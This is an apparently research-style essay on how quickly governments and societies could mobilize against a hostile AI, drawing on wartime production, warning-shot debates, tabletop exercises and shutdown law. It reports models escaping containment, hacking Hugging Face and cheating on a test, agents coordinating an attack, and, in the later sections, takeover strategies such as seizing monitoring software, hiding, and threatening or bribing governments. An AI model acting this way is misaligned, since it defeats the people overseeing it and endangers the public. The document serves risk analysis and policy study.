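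Shell production is still expanding nearly five years into the war. On November 12, 2026, France ordered the arms maker KNDS to raise output at one plant from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026). This 2.5-fold increase is due to take about three years, even though the factory already exists.

The American program has gone worse. The US Army aimed to raise production from about 14,000 shells a month to 100,000 by October 2025. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the Army was making 36,000 a month in March 2026. Production grew about 26% a year. The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026).

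Army officials had been more optimistic. In June 2025 they said output was 40,000 shells a month and expected to reach the goal only a few months late, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). In February 2026 the Army's head of acquisition, Brent Ingraham, told Congress the figure was 56,000, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The inspector general's lower figure is probably more accurate, since the Army accepted the report as written.

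The United States first doubled its artillery production by expanding existing plants, according to the U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*. General Dynamics opened a new $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, in May 2024 to make 30,000 steel shell bodies a month, but by March 2026 the plant had not made one that met the Army's specifications.

The company had chosen to adapt equipment designed for an older, slightly smaller shell. According to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), the Army said the company did this because the equipment was available and adapting it should have been faster than buying new machines. Officials knew the plan was risky. The contractor had 20 years of experience with shell bodies, but another of its plants, in Scranton, Pennsylvania, was also making fewer than half of the 35,000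 it was supposed to make each month.

Without Mesquite, the Army could reach only 71,000 shells a month, even if the other three suppliers of shell bodies met all their targets. It expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 a month by December 2027, but that will be of little use without enough bodies to fill. The Army now plans to get 20,000 a month from Mesquite, and another 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028. General Dynamics is putting in its own money to finish the Mesquite plant.

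A new tank shell is even further behind. A federal watchdog found that the contractor had delivered 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*).

Ukraine did better from a lower starting point. In 2024 it made very few shells, none of them 155-millimeter. By December 2026 it was making about half of the roughly one million shells it needs each year, according to *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem* (Axe, 2026).

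### Drones since 2022

Many people doubted President Volodymyr Zelensky when he promised in December 2023 that Ukraine would make a million drones the following year. In July 2026 he said Ukraine was making 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's November report *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts 2026 production of first-person-view drones at 8 to 9 million.

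These are wartime figures, and Ukraine has reasons to sound strong. Reports also confuse production with purchases. According to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026), the ministry said in October that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Some of that rise may mean that the state bought more of what factories could already make, but production has clearly grown enormously.

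Production of small drones can grow quickly because workers can assemble them at a bench from motors, cameras and circuit boards that civilian suppliers, many of them in China, already make in huge numbers. An artillery shell has fewer parts, but it needs heavy forging equipment and explosives that only a few companies produce. Production of larger drones has also grown, but to lower levels. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and wanted to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

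### Do today's economies mobilize more slowly than in 1942?

American factories made more than five times as many tanks in 1942 as in the previous year and a half. In the four years after Russia invaded Ukraine, American factories could not triple their output of a much simpler product.

The recent effort was far smaller, though. World War II took more than a third of American GDP at its peak, while the $4.5 billion for shells comes to less than 0.01 percent of GDP a year. EU governments raised their defense spending by about 79 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors, but they did not ban car production or ration tires. They could also buy abroad, and 78 percent of their arms purchases in the first 16 months of the war in Ukraine came from outside the EU. Western countries have been expanding arms production while the rest of their economies carried on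 much as usual, unlike the United States in 1942.

Ukraine is closer to wartime America, and its drone makers have grown at roughly American wartime rates. GM's ventilators and the armored trucks of 2007 suggest that American firms can still move quickly, at least on a small scale, when they have a working design and a committed buyer.

Some of the slowness has little to do with effort. The Mesquite plant had money, a customer and official attention, but produced nothing usable. European arms makers had spent decades producing at low rates, and the auditors warn that shortages of materials, components and skilled staff may limit what extra money can achieve. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China when money is no object, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

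No rich country has tried to convert its whole economy since 1945, so nobody knows for certain how quickly one could do it now. A Western country under direct attack would probably convert its existing factories about as quickly as the United States did in 1942. It would probably take longer to build new specialised plants, and it might have fewer suitable factories to convert.

### Slow responses that a fair sample would include

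Three shocks are a very small sample, and two of them are American. The products add more examples, but they are not independent, because masks, ventilators and vaccines all depended on the same frightened governments in the same year. Most of the rows in Epoch AI's table involve American industry, which was out of reach of enemy bombers in World War II. Soviet factories were within reach, and Soviet tank production accelerated the least of the four wartime products.

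The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember Pearl Harbor, September 11 and COVID-19 partly because the response was so large, so an average taken from them will make societies look faster than they usually are. Similar events drew much weaker responses:

- The United States entered World War I in April 1917. When the fighting ended 19 months later, its troops in France were still using mostly French and British artillery and aircraft.
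- Islamist militants bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people. Al-Qaeda killed 17 American sailors aboard the USS Cole in October 2000. The United States investigated both attacks as crimes, and had not retaliated militarily for either by September 11.
- The influenza pandemic that began in 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans. Most schools, shops and offices stayed open.

Leaving out such cases mainly makes a large response look more likely than it is. It has less effect on estimates of how long factories take once a government has committed, though World War I suggests those estimates are also too optimistic.

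## Would people respond to a hostile AI as they did to these events?

Al-Qaeda's bombings before 2001 led to criminal investigations, and its hijackings in 2001 led to a war. A hostile AI could likewise meet a weak response or a very strong one. Much of the debate about this concerns warning shots, AI incidents that alarm people but leave them able to respond. People who worry about AI disagree about whether a warning shot would come before a serious attack and whether governments would use it well.

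### Why some people expect a strong response

The hopeful argument starts from the fact that AIs make mistakes. Planning to take over the world would be extremely hard, because the outcome depends on how billions of people react, and an AI could hardly test their reactions without exposing itself. Some hostile AIs would underestimate the difficulty and attack first.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare. The right answer is ten, and the estimates are normally distributed around it, with about two-thirds within two years. The lowest estimate will usually be three or four years. The AI that made it would attack with less than half the preparation it needed and would probably fail.

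Optimists expect people to react strongly to such a failure, even if few die. They can point to the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It caused no immediate deaths, but US regulators approved no new reactors until 2012. The accident was only one reason, since utilities had already begun canceling orders as costs rose.

The calculation assumes that the AIs make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. A few companies train the leading models and run many copies of each, and copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. With only three independent estimates, the lowest would typically be around eight years. A newer AI might also need much less preparation and be ready before the overconfident ones attacked. And people who had easily beaten a clumsy attack might conclude that hostile AIs were nothing to worry about.

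There is also reason to hope that people would fight back once an AI takeover was under way. In civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning, even though they disagree about who should rule. Almost everybody would lose from an AI takeover, so people should find it easier to unite against one.

People who make this argument admit that a common interest may not be enough. Most French people had good reason to oppose the German occupation in 1940, but much of French industry was soon filling German orders. Workers needed their wages, and anyone who resisted alone took a great risk. People could face the same choice under a hostile AI that controlled their pay or food.

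### Why others expect very little

The case for doubting that people would respond to a hostile AI in the same way relies heavily on what governments failed to do after COVID-19. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) discusses gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious to study them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

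Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that it did should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments. Few scientists do this work, and Yudkowsky and Soares see almost no benefit from it. They say it continued largely unrestricted in August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. Restricting AI would be much harder, because companies expect to earn enormous sums from it.

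Governments do sometimes act on a warning. Governments and many companies repaired computers before the year 2000 bug could do much harm, and from 1991 the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. In both cases officials knew what needed fixing and no powerful industry stood to lose, but neither is true of AI policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that any clear disaster would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so it would give no warning. People might draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against the next attack.

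Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a harsher reaction. Some American officials already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein before September 11, and the attacks gave them an opportunity, although Iraq had played no part in them. The two suggest that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if some of them had prepared to do so.

Their claim about superintelligence is plausible for an AI that can choose when to act, but an AI facing replacement or exposure may have to act while people still run the power plants it depends on.

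### A warning is easier to ignore than an attack

The two sides disagree partly because one is talking about warnings and the other about open attacks. After a warning, officials have to write new rules and impose costs on powerful companies to prevent a harm that may never come. In an open attack, officials are in danger themselves and can use powers they already have.

The weak reform of virus research, like the mild American response to al-Qaeda before 2001, is evidence of how people respond to warnings, but poor evidence of how they behave under attack. Many of the governments that did not reform virus research after the pandemic had acted quickly in March 2020, once they were in danger themselves.

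Pearl Harbor, Flight 93 and the lockdowns are the better guide to how people would respond to an open attack. Each time, people acted quickly once they understood the danger, but they had little reason to doubt that it was real. If an AI did its damage in small steps that each looked like an accident or an ordinary crime, officials might treat every step as a warning and never respond as they would to an attack.

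Governments sometimes take a danger seriously before anyone has seen it. The British and American governments acted on physicists' warnings about the atomic bomb years before one existed, but their main response was to try to build one first. A government that became convinced of the power of superintelligence might also try to build it first.

### How governments and companies reacted in 2026

The closest thing to a test so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws when they escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took information that helped them cheat on OpenAI's test (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). About 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on tasks, had used a message board to cooperate, and around 700 joined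 the attack (Jackson and Ford, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026).

- July 16: Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems.
- July 21: OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.
- July 23: The White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. A Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed making AI companies build in a "kill switch". Under their bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
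- July 28: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, as described by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- August 26: OpenAI published its findings and described how it would strengthen security and monitoring, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
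- September 3: The lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws called recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
- September 14: President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against smothering innovation. Both remarks appear in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).
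- September 29: Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- October 1: A Republican objection had blocked a safety bill backed by Senator Mark Warner, as reported by Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Politicians proposed laws within days, but more than ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure they had not passed one. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after September 11. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models killed nobody and did limited damage. The incident is closer to the al-Qaeda bombings of the 1990s, though milder than even those.

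Yudkowsky and Soares had described the world's reaction to earlier signs as a "collective shrug", but the reaction in 2026 was stronger. Solender found several new bipartisan efforts after current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees warned publicly in September about the dangers. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do.

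Companies mostly tried to contain their models better while continuing to develop them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development. But the employees who signed the July statement accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). American car makers had the same problem before the government ordered them all to stop making civilian cars in 1942.

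There were also signs that people were getting used to such incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related ones had been happening inside the company for a while. The attack also gave Hugging Face a reason to use more AI. The company used AI to detect and investigate the break-in, and when the leading models refused to help analyze the malicious software, it turned to another model, GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

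Doubt about who was responsible can delay a response. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were involved, and the public learned whose they were only five days after the company's announcement. OpenAI had missed earlier signs, including one that an internal team saw in late May. It also had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI that hid its involvement could make the delay much longer.

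### Which incidents lead to lasting change?

Researchers who want a halt to superintelligence have proposed eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The incident has to be likely, come early enough to act on, shock people, happen over a short period and go beyond what they expected. People also have to blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and somebody has to have a workable policy ready. By these standards, the most often discussed incidents all have serious weaknesses.

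| Incident | Strengths as a warning | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Shocking, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI, and likely to increase demand for AI in medicine |
| AI in military command | Already in use | Mostly secret and gradual, and attractive to armies |
| Armed robots used by soldiers or police | Very shocking to watch | Gradual, with blame likely to fall on the robots' makers or the police |
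| Much better drone software | Could alarm military leaders | Likely to lead to more military spending on AI |
| Cyberattack on vital services | Likely, and shocking if daily life stops | Familiar, and likely to increase demand for AI in defense |

Past cyberattacks support the point about daily life. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field took much notice. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attack did no physical damage, but the company shut down its pipeline, drivers queued for gasoline and the White House got involved.

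These grades are judgments, and they don't cover the case that matters most here, an AI acting against people on its own. An attack by such an AI would meet some of the conditions better than the incidents in the table did. If the AI attacked openly, people could easily blame AI and would be less likely to ask for more of it. The attack would most easily fail the timing condition, because it might come too late for new policy to help.

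Chatham House, a British research institute, studied three earlier crises for lessons about AI. One was the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments made sweeping changes to bank regulation. All the major economies had suffered at once, experts understood how the crisis had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act.

The second crisis was WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying an internet address. Britain later reorganized how it handles cyberattacks, but the attack led to very little international regulation because no institution had responsibility for the problem.

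COVID-19 did far more damage but, in Chatham House's view, led to few lasting international arrangements. Governments disagreed about the virus's origin, the public distrusted experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting change if its harm is undeniable and affects all major powers equally, people respect the experts in the field, and the field already has institutions for cooperation.

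The record on international treaties is similar. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions on nuclear accidents. It helped that the fallout had crossed borders, that the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that the agency had the staff to draft the agreements. The Three Mile Island accident had led to no treaty, partly because its effects stayed within the United States. A ready solution also helps. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole in it. By then DuPont, which made the chemicals, could profit from substitutes.

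Analysts drew these conditions from a handful of cases whose outcomes they already knew, so the conditions may fit the past better than they predict the future. They also concern lasting reforms rather than immediate responses. British hospitals shut down computers during WannaCry without waiting for an international agreement, and defenders could cut power to a data center without one too. A hostile AI running in many countries would be harder to stop without cooperation, and no international body for AI has the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986.

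### What would the public accept?

Americans say they want tighter control of AI. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. That October, a campaign called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The organizers reported polling in which 64 percent supported this position and only 5 percent supported the status quo.

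The poll's organizers were campaigning for a ban, and most of the people who answered had probably never had to think about its drawbacks. Delaying a technology that doesn't exist yet is much easier to accept than shutting down systems that people use at work. People may not do what they tell a pollster, as Collins found with displays of solidarity after September 11.

However, public opinion before an attack may understate what people would accept during one, as it did before Pearl Harbor. Fear of an AI might keep people away from work, much as fear of infection kept them out of shops in 2020, though power-plant workers who stayed home would also be cutting off their neighbors' electricity.

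## How could a hostile AI delay the response?

An AI that could choose when to attack would wait until it no longer needed the people who run the power plants. A walkout would then do the AI little harm, however fast people organized it. The speed of past mobilizations matters most if somebody catches the AI early or it gives itself away.

### Why it would hide at first

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, how an AI takeover might unfold. In Shulman's main scenario, the AIs first gain control of the computers they run on, including the software that is supposed to monitor them. People keep building data centers, chip factories and robots because the test results look good. Rival powers may also build automated armies for fear of falling behind. The takeover comes when those machines disobey people's orders, so people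 would learn of the danger only after losing the means to fight it.

Shulman thinks the AI is most vulnerable at the beginning, because there are a limited number of giant computing sites, they are easy to identify, and people can still physically destroy them. A very large model also needs a lot of hardware to run. Shulman imagines an 80-terabyte model on chips with 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory each, so a single working copy would need 500 to 1,000 chips. The AI could make smaller versions of itself that keep some of its abilities. It could also store a full copy cheaply on ordinary disks, but that copy couldn't run without enough chips. Shulman therefore expects the AI to start a takeover in secret if it can.

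Hiding is difficult, though, because as long as people are training and grading the AI, it has to keep producing work they rate highly, including work on how to catch a hostile AI. Shulman thinks this puts it in a far more difficult position than any human conspiracy. Waiting also gives people more time to find it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* gives another reason the AI might stop hiding early. An AI that wants a more capable successor has to make sure the successor will share its goals, a problem human researchers have not solved either. If the AI decides this is too risky, it may flee and try to survive as it is.

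### Threats and offers

An AI exposed too early could still use threats to delay the response. Shulman compares this to dealing with a nuclear power. If the AI could credibly threaten to kill most of a country's people, a government able to destroy the AI's data centers would have to choose between attacking, which would probably mean death, and accepting promises that might be true. Some governments would hesitate. The AI could make surrender more tempting by sparing those who gave in, or by threatening leaders personally.

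The AI could also offer its technology to countries that are behind in AI. They might want it badly enough to provide land, power and workers for new data centers and robots, and each would worry that a rival would take the deal if it refused. Patel doubted that any government would be that foolish. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, including that treating its partners well afterwards would take very little of its resources. He doesn't think persuasion always works, since people resist it, but he expects it to work better alongside threats and rewards.

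His historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Most of the soldiers who brought the empire down were local people who hated its rulers, and the Spanish later subjugated them as well. The comparison may overstate how easily an AI could find allies. Spain's allies had old enemies to defeat and could not have known what Spanish rule would bring, whereas governments today have heard years of warnings about AI. But a single defecting country with enough electricity and industry could keep the AI running after everyone else had shut it down.

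Threats and offers would mainly lengthen the interval between recognition and decision.

### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in which the players reached a decision but still judged that they had lost. The post, from AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter The Real AI, was online by April 13, 2026. Krueger had taken part in the exercise in Washington about a year earlier, with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The exercise followed the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses very rapidly.

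The AI in the exercise turned against people openly, so the players had an unambiguous warning. They agreed to shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, which took a few months of game time. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers around the world. Most players concluded that it would probably find a way to rebuild its power.

The few months it took to unplug the world's data centers were part of a game, not a measurement, and so was the AI's ability to survive on a handful of machines. Shulman's calculations suggest that a very large model could not do much on so few machines, although a smaller version might. Players also don't face voters, blackouts or the deaths of relatives, so they may decide more quickly or more recklessly than real officials would.

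This exercise revealed two problems that a plan on paper can miss: copies of the AI outside the data centers, and the loss of friendly AIs that might have helped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also warns that tracking down a rogue AI outside data centers could be effectively impossible. A shutdown that takes months may therefore achieve much less than one done in a day.

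### Officials who did not know whom to fight

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND began running in spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half of each two-hour session, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had acted on their own, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

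The players' plans depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they might hesitate even if everybody agreed the attack was serious. But they found some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

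In all four exercises, players doubted that the United States could widely shut down the machines at risk. They didn't know which ones were most vulnerable or how to reach all the companies that owned them. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate. In two groups, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, because a crowd might also wreck equipment the defenders needed.

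RAND chose to reveal the culprit after a week in the scenario, so the exercise does not show how long attribution would take. Rich Girven reports that RAND's team had run 52 such sessions across nine scenarios. Repeating them helps show which problems recur, but players' estimates of timing are still guesses.

European officials had similar trouble in exercises that simulated a milder crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fictional criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Participants spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. Acting against the model's developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

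### Who can order a shutdown?

Nobody has a single switch that can turn off AI. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies are also testing layers of defenses to detect suspicious agents, stop them and cut off their resources.

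Legal powers are patchy as well:

- **European Union:** The AI Act requires providers to design certain systems so that they can halt safely. But according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), no authority can order a running system to do so.
- **United Kingdom:** Lord Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centers, ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward a similar amendment with the support of 11 MPs, according to TechRound. It would let ministers act against a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life.
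- **United States:** The government has no law written for this purpose, but in June 2026 it used export controls to much the same effect.

The American case is the best evidence of how fast an order can work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreigners, including those inside the United States and some of its own staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 at the time. Anthropic saw no way to comply except by disabling both models for everyone, and it did so before midnight (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

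Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and objected to the order, but obeyed it. The government probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export license, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Officials had often used this power to control chip sales to China, but never so broadly. They lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Willison, 2026).

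Those few hours are close to the best case. One company controlled access to both models, it cooperated, and the models were not trying to stay online. The order also cut off customers' access, which is easier than making sure no copy is running anywhere. It relied on a law meant for exports, and a court might not have let the government use that law against a purely domestic system.

Most proposals try to settle such questions in advance. *The Law of Stop* recommends emergency orders to the companies that supply computing power, host models and connect AI agents to their tools. Each order would expire after a short time unless officials could show it was still needed. Because no single company controls every place where the AI would have to be stopped, all of them would need to agree on a plan before the AI went into use. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident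 regime* (2025) would have developers report an incident to the government within 24 hours, after which an agency could coordinate containment.

Gruetzemacher would keep step-by-step escalation for an AI that resists and use automatic circuit breakers for accidents. Somani and colleagues want AI developers to practice their escalation plans regularly. These ideas are useful, but they are still only proposals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which calls for the world to build an "off switch" for AI, still lists a suitable emergency plan among its open questions.

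If an AI had already spread worldwide, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools built to fight the rogue one. Only the AI tools would spare the defenders' own electronics and communications.

### The defenders use AI too

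The Pentagon has found it hard to give up an AI model. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Anthropic's Claude within six months, after a dispute over how the military could use the model. By then staff were using Claude to write software, analyze information and help plan operations. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Palantir, a defense contractor, had to replace Claude in a targeting and intelligence system and rebuild parts of the software. One executive said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

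Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Some of the delay was deliberate, because staff liked Claude and expected the dispute to end. They would presumably move faster if Claude were attacking them, and officials could waive certification. In that dispute, though, the Pentagon could switch to models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. If nobody knew which models were hostile, the defenders might have to stop using all of them at once.

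Software would be a particular problem. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). In an emergency that required faster work than normal, engineers who had to repair a power company's control systems without AI would be slower than usual.

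The main argument for keeping trustworthy AIs running is that they could compete with a hostile one. Krueger thinks his group may have hurt itself by unplugging every AI that could have done so. He cites AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea that if some AIs are reliably on people's side and as capable as a hostile one, they can copy any strategy it uses, so the side with more resources should win. In each of RAND's four exercises, at least some players also wanted AI to help defend against AI-driven cyberattacks.

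Chan and colleagues think defenses could keep pace with attacks in largely digital fields, because AI speeds up both. They are less hopeful about physical defenses. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

All this assumes the defenders can tell which AIs to trust. In Shulman's main scenario they can't, because the hostile AIs have already taken over the rest. Krueger also worries that people might have to hand the whole war effort to AIs that act too fast for anyone to follow. AI help seems safest where people can check the result before using it, as with a software fix that engineers can test on an isolated machine. It is much riskier in a fight that leaves no time to check.

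### Moving Soviet factories east

Two countries have had to mobilize while an enemy was attacking their industry and power supply. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, and two days later Soviet leaders set up a council to organize an evacuation. By November, German forces held territory that had contained about 40 percent of the prewar population and produced more than half of the country's coal and steel.

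By the official count, workers moved 1,523 industrial enterprises between July and November, mostly to the Urals, the Volga region, Siberia and Central Asia. The evacuation filled about 1.5 million railway wagons. At least 10 million people also moved, though estimates vary widely. The last train left the Kharkov tank factory in October, days before the Germans took the city. In December, its workers finished their first 25 tanks in Nizhny Tagil, more than 1,000 miles away, using parts they had brought with them.

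The country's output fell sharply in the meantime, with aircraft production dropping from more than 2,300 in September 1941 to about 600 in November. But output recovered quickly. Officials reported that over 1,200 of the large evacuated plants were working again by the middle of 1942. That year the country made about 25,000 aircraft and 24,000 tanks, up from fewer than 16,000 aircraft and 7,000 tanks in 1941.

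The evacuation was largely improvised, but the government had built heavy industry in the Urals during the 1930s, so many plants moved to places that already had power, railways and skilled workers. The rapid mobilization caused hardship for civilians. Mark Harrison estimates that the whole economy shrank by about a third between 1940 and 1942, even as arms production rose sharply.

Soviet managers knew where the German army was and could move machines out of its reach, but distance doesn't protect a factory from an AI that reaches it through its computers. The closest equivalent would be to disconnect the factory from outside networks and run it by hand, where its workers still know how. Like the Soviet evacuation, this would probably reduce output a lot at first.

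### Ukraine's first weeks

Ukraine mobilized people within days. Russia began its full-scale invasion before dawn on February 24, 2022, and the Ukrainian government declared martial law and a general mobilization the same day. By the next day, officials had handed out about 18,000 rifles to volunteers in Kyiv. The Territorial Defense Forces, which recruit people to guard their own areas, reported about 100,000 new members in roughly the first ten days. Some recruiting offices had to turn people away.

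A law expanding this force had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier, so volunteers had units to join, though many of these were half-formed. Ukraine also had hundreds of thousands of veterans from eight years of fighting in the east. It was mainly regular soldiers and artillery that stopped the Russian columns near Kyiv, while many volunteers guarded roads and bridges. Some volunteers were nervous and poorly trained, and fired on their own side.

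Luckily, Ukraine had disconnected its power grid from those of Russia and Belarus hours before the invasion, for a test that was supposed to last three days. The grid then ran alone for three weeks, until European operators connected it to theirs on March 16, a step they had planned for 2023. Repair crews restored lines throughout this period, often close to the fighting.

Russia attacked the grid much more heavily from October. On November 23, missiles blacked out most of the country and forced its nuclear plants offline. Two days later the grid was meeting about 70 percent of demand. Crews could work that fast because they mostly rerouted power and repaired or replaced parts. Large transformers take many months to make, so Ukraine depended on its spares and on donations from abroad.

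Like the Soviet Union, Ukraine knew at once who was attacking. It also kept most of its phones and internet working, which let officials tell volunteers where to go and repair crews what to fix. People might turn out just as quickly against a hostile AI, but they would need instructions from someone they could trust, over a network the AI did not control.

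## How many human workers does an AI depend on, and how long could it run without them?

Ukraine's grid survived the winter of 2022 partly because its repair crews kept coming to work. A hostile AI would need similar crews, along with the people who supply their fuel and spare parts. The effect of a walkout would depend on who left, because losing some workers would disrupt the AI's operations within hours, and losing others would do so only after years.

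### Inside the data center

Data centers employ few people once they are built. A typical one supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to US Chamber of Commerce figures in Fortune (2026). In Abilene, Texas, the main developer of a giant AI site promised only 57 permanent jobs, though the real number will probably be in the low hundreds, according to Quartz (2026). By March 2026 the site had the computing power of 255,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects to employ about 500 people at its site in Louisiana, and Microsoft up to 600 at one in Indiana. Data center workers monitor the power and cooling systems, service the backup generators and fix whatever breaks.

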